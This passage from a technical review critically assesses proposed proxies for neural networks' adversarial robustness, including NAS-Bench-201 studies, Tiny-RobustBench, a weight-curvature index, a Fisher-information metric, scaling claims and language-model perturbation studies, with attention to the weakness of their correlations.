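Other studies vary the architecture and keep the training the same. *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (Jung, Lukasik and Keuper, 2023) attacked all 6,466 distinct architectures in the NAS-Bench-201 search space with FGSM, PGD, APGD and Square Attack, each at several perturbation budgets. A measure based on the Jacobian correlated well with the ranking of architectures by robustness to FGSM. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper, 2023) tested further proxies on the same dataset, and Feng and colleagues cite it as evidence that some proxies for ordinary accuracy also work for robustness.

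Feng and colleagues, who call the dataset NAS-Bench-201-R, used it to test a score they compute from untrained weights. At a budget of 0.1/255, tau was 0.38 under all four attacks, but it varied more between attacks as the budget grew. At the largest budget, tau was 0.46 under FGSM, 0.28 under PGD, and between −0.07 and 0.09 under APGD and Square Attack.

The paper attributes the lower correlation under PGD to the networks, none of which had adversarial training. Nearly all of them have close to zero accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so their ranking is mostly noise. This explanation is plausible, but it also casts doubt on the high correlation under FGSM. If networks withstand FGSM at a budget at which PGD breaks them, their FGSM accuracy measures how badly a one-step attack works on them. A proxy that predicts FGSM accuracy may therefore be predicting the attack's failures, and the same doubt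 applies to the Jacobian measure.

*Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) removes this problem by training all 6,466 architectures adversarially. Among the weaker architectures, ranking by accuracy on unaltered images gave much the same order as ranking by robust accuracy, but the two orders differed among the best ones. Identifying poor architectures is therefore not enough to show that a proxy measures robustness, and ordering the good ones is a harder test.

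### Tiny-RobustBench

Feng and colleagues built their own dataset, Tiny-RobustBench, by adversarially training 223 architectures from the DARTS search space. On these networks, their score had a tau of 0.33 with accuracy under attack, so it ordered about two pairs in three correctly. They also tested seven earlier proxies, which people had designed to predict ordinary accuracy:

| Proxy | Tau with accuracy under attack |
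|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues' score | 0.33 |
| synflow | 0.23 |
| grad_norm | 0.15 |
| snip | 0.15 |
| grasp | 0.10 |
| fisher | −0.01 |
| jacob_cov | −0.14 |
| MGM | −0.29 |

With 223 networks, an uninformative proxy would have a tau within about 0.09 of zero in 95% of samples, so the new score's correlation is real but modest. Its lead over MGM is less clear than it appears in the table. MGM is the average of the same kernel that the new score combines with input curvature, and reversing MGM's sign gives a tau of 0.29.

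Curvature alone seems to do about as well as the full score. The constant t controls how much the kernel matters. When Feng and colleagues cut t to a hundredth of its usual value, which should leave little except the curvature term, tau was 0.29, so including the kernel adds only about 0.04 to tau. At a hundred times the usual t, tau fell to 0.26. They ran these tests on the same 223 networks as the main comparison, so the results are not an independent check on the choice of t.

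### The weight-curvature index

Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Understanding Adversarially Robust Generalization via Weight-Curvature Index*, propose a measure that combines weight norms with flatness:

WCI = Σ over layers k of √(‖W_k‖_F² · Tr(H_k))

Here ‖W_k‖_F is the Frobenius norm of layer k's weights, and Tr(H_k) is the sum of the diagonal entries of the Hessian of the adversarial loss with respect to those weights.

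The formula comes from a bound on the robust generalization gap for networks with random noise in their weights. For a layer whose noise has variance σ², the bound contains the terms ‖W_k‖_F²/(2λσ²) and Tr(H_k)σ², where λ is a constant. More noise shrinks the first term and increases the second. At the σ² that minimizes their sum, the sum is √(2/λ) times the layer's contribution to the index. Doubling a layer's weights without changing the network's output doubles the norm and divides the trace by four, so the index stays the same. Multiplying the network's output scores can change the index, however, because curvature in the weights also depends on the network's confidence.

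Xu and Zhang tracked a ResNet-18 through 200 epochs of adversarial training on each of three datasets. The index and the gap rose together during robust overfitting, and the same happened with several forms of regularisation and data augmentation. They call this a strong correlation, but it comes from a handful of training runs. Successive epochs of one run are not independent networks, and any quantity that grows steadily late in training, such as the epoch number, would also follow the gap. They did not test whether the index can rank separately trained networks.

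They also used the index to lower the learning rate during training. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at the last epoch rose from 46.35% to 52.98%, but the best accuracy during training rose only from 53.04% to 53.80%. Most of the benefit therefore came from preventing overfitting, which early stopping does with less computation. Computing the Hessian traces made training considerably slower.

### The Fisher-information metric

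Zhang and colleagues (2026) base their proxy for robustness on the Fisher information matrix:

F(x) = Σ over k of p(x, k) · ∇log p(x, k) ∇log p(x, k)ᵀ

The gradients are with respect to the input. Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two distributions are. For a small perturbation δ, the divergence between the old and new predictions is about ½ δᵀF(x)δ, so the largest eigenvalue of F(x) gives the sensitivity in the worst direction. R_norm averages this eigenvalue over images, so lower is better. R_spec averages its reciprocal, so higher is better.

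The team compared both with attacks on four CIFAR-10 networks, using 500 images, 20 steps of PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack.

| Network | R_norm | R_spec | PGD success rate | Carlini–Wagner success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 94.81% | 54.55% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 89.19% | 22.97% |
| ViT-B-16 | 0.61 | 77.36 | 96.97% | 39.39% |
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 55.95% | 14.29% |

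The tau between R_norm and the success rates is 0.33 for PGD and 0.67 for Carlini–Wagner. R_spec ranks the networks in exactly the same order as the Carlini–Wagner success rates. But four networks have only 24 possible orders, so a random order would reach a tau of at least 0.33 in 38% of cases, at least 0.67 in 17%, and an exact match in about 4%. The team also tested two versions of its metric against two attacks, which gave it more than one chance of finding a match.

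Zhang and colleagues ranked the networks' robustness from architecture alone, but the ranking matched the experimental results poorly. It placed VGG16 second from the bottom and ViT-B-16 at the top. In the experiment, VGG16 was the most robust network under both attacks, and PGD succeeded more often on ViT-B-16 than on any other network.

Scaling up all the scores would improve both versions of the metric on most images without changing any decisions, because F(x) shrinks towards zero as the probability of the predicted class approaches 1. R_spec is especially sensitive to this, because one image with an eigenvalue near zero can dominate the average. This may be why VGG16's R_spec is almost 800 times ResNet18's. Computing R_norm for a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 also took about three times as long as running PGD.

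### Larger vision models and language models

For larger vision models, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that size itself predicts robustness. Its fitted line is

attack success rate = 141.18 − 13.39 · log₁₀(number of parameters)

so a model with ten times as many parameters has a success rate about 13 points lower. Success rates ran from nearly 50% for ResNet50 to below 15% for DINOv2-G, a very large vision transformer. The paper concludes that size may matter more than the training method.

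In the study of 1,344 networks, the number of parameters had almost no correlation with robust accuracy (tau = 0.02). That study included only three network sizes, but it differs more from the study behind the fitted line in what counts as an attack. The fitted line averages over random perturbations, geometric masks, inserted objects, and two sets of corrupted or restyled images. None of these changes were optimised against the model being tested, so resistance to them is poor evidence of adversarial robustness.

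Language models pose a further problem because they have no agreed equivalent of the norm ball. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) measured how several kinds of text perturbation affected models' outputs, internal representations and attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. The severity ranking of the perturbations depended on the metric and was only partly consistent between models. In a matched comparison of adversarial perturbations, both external and internal metrics showed that the models were disrupted. But after adjusting for each model's normal performance, the differences in output loss did not support a single robustness ranking of the model families, so there was no reliable ranking for an internal metric to predict.
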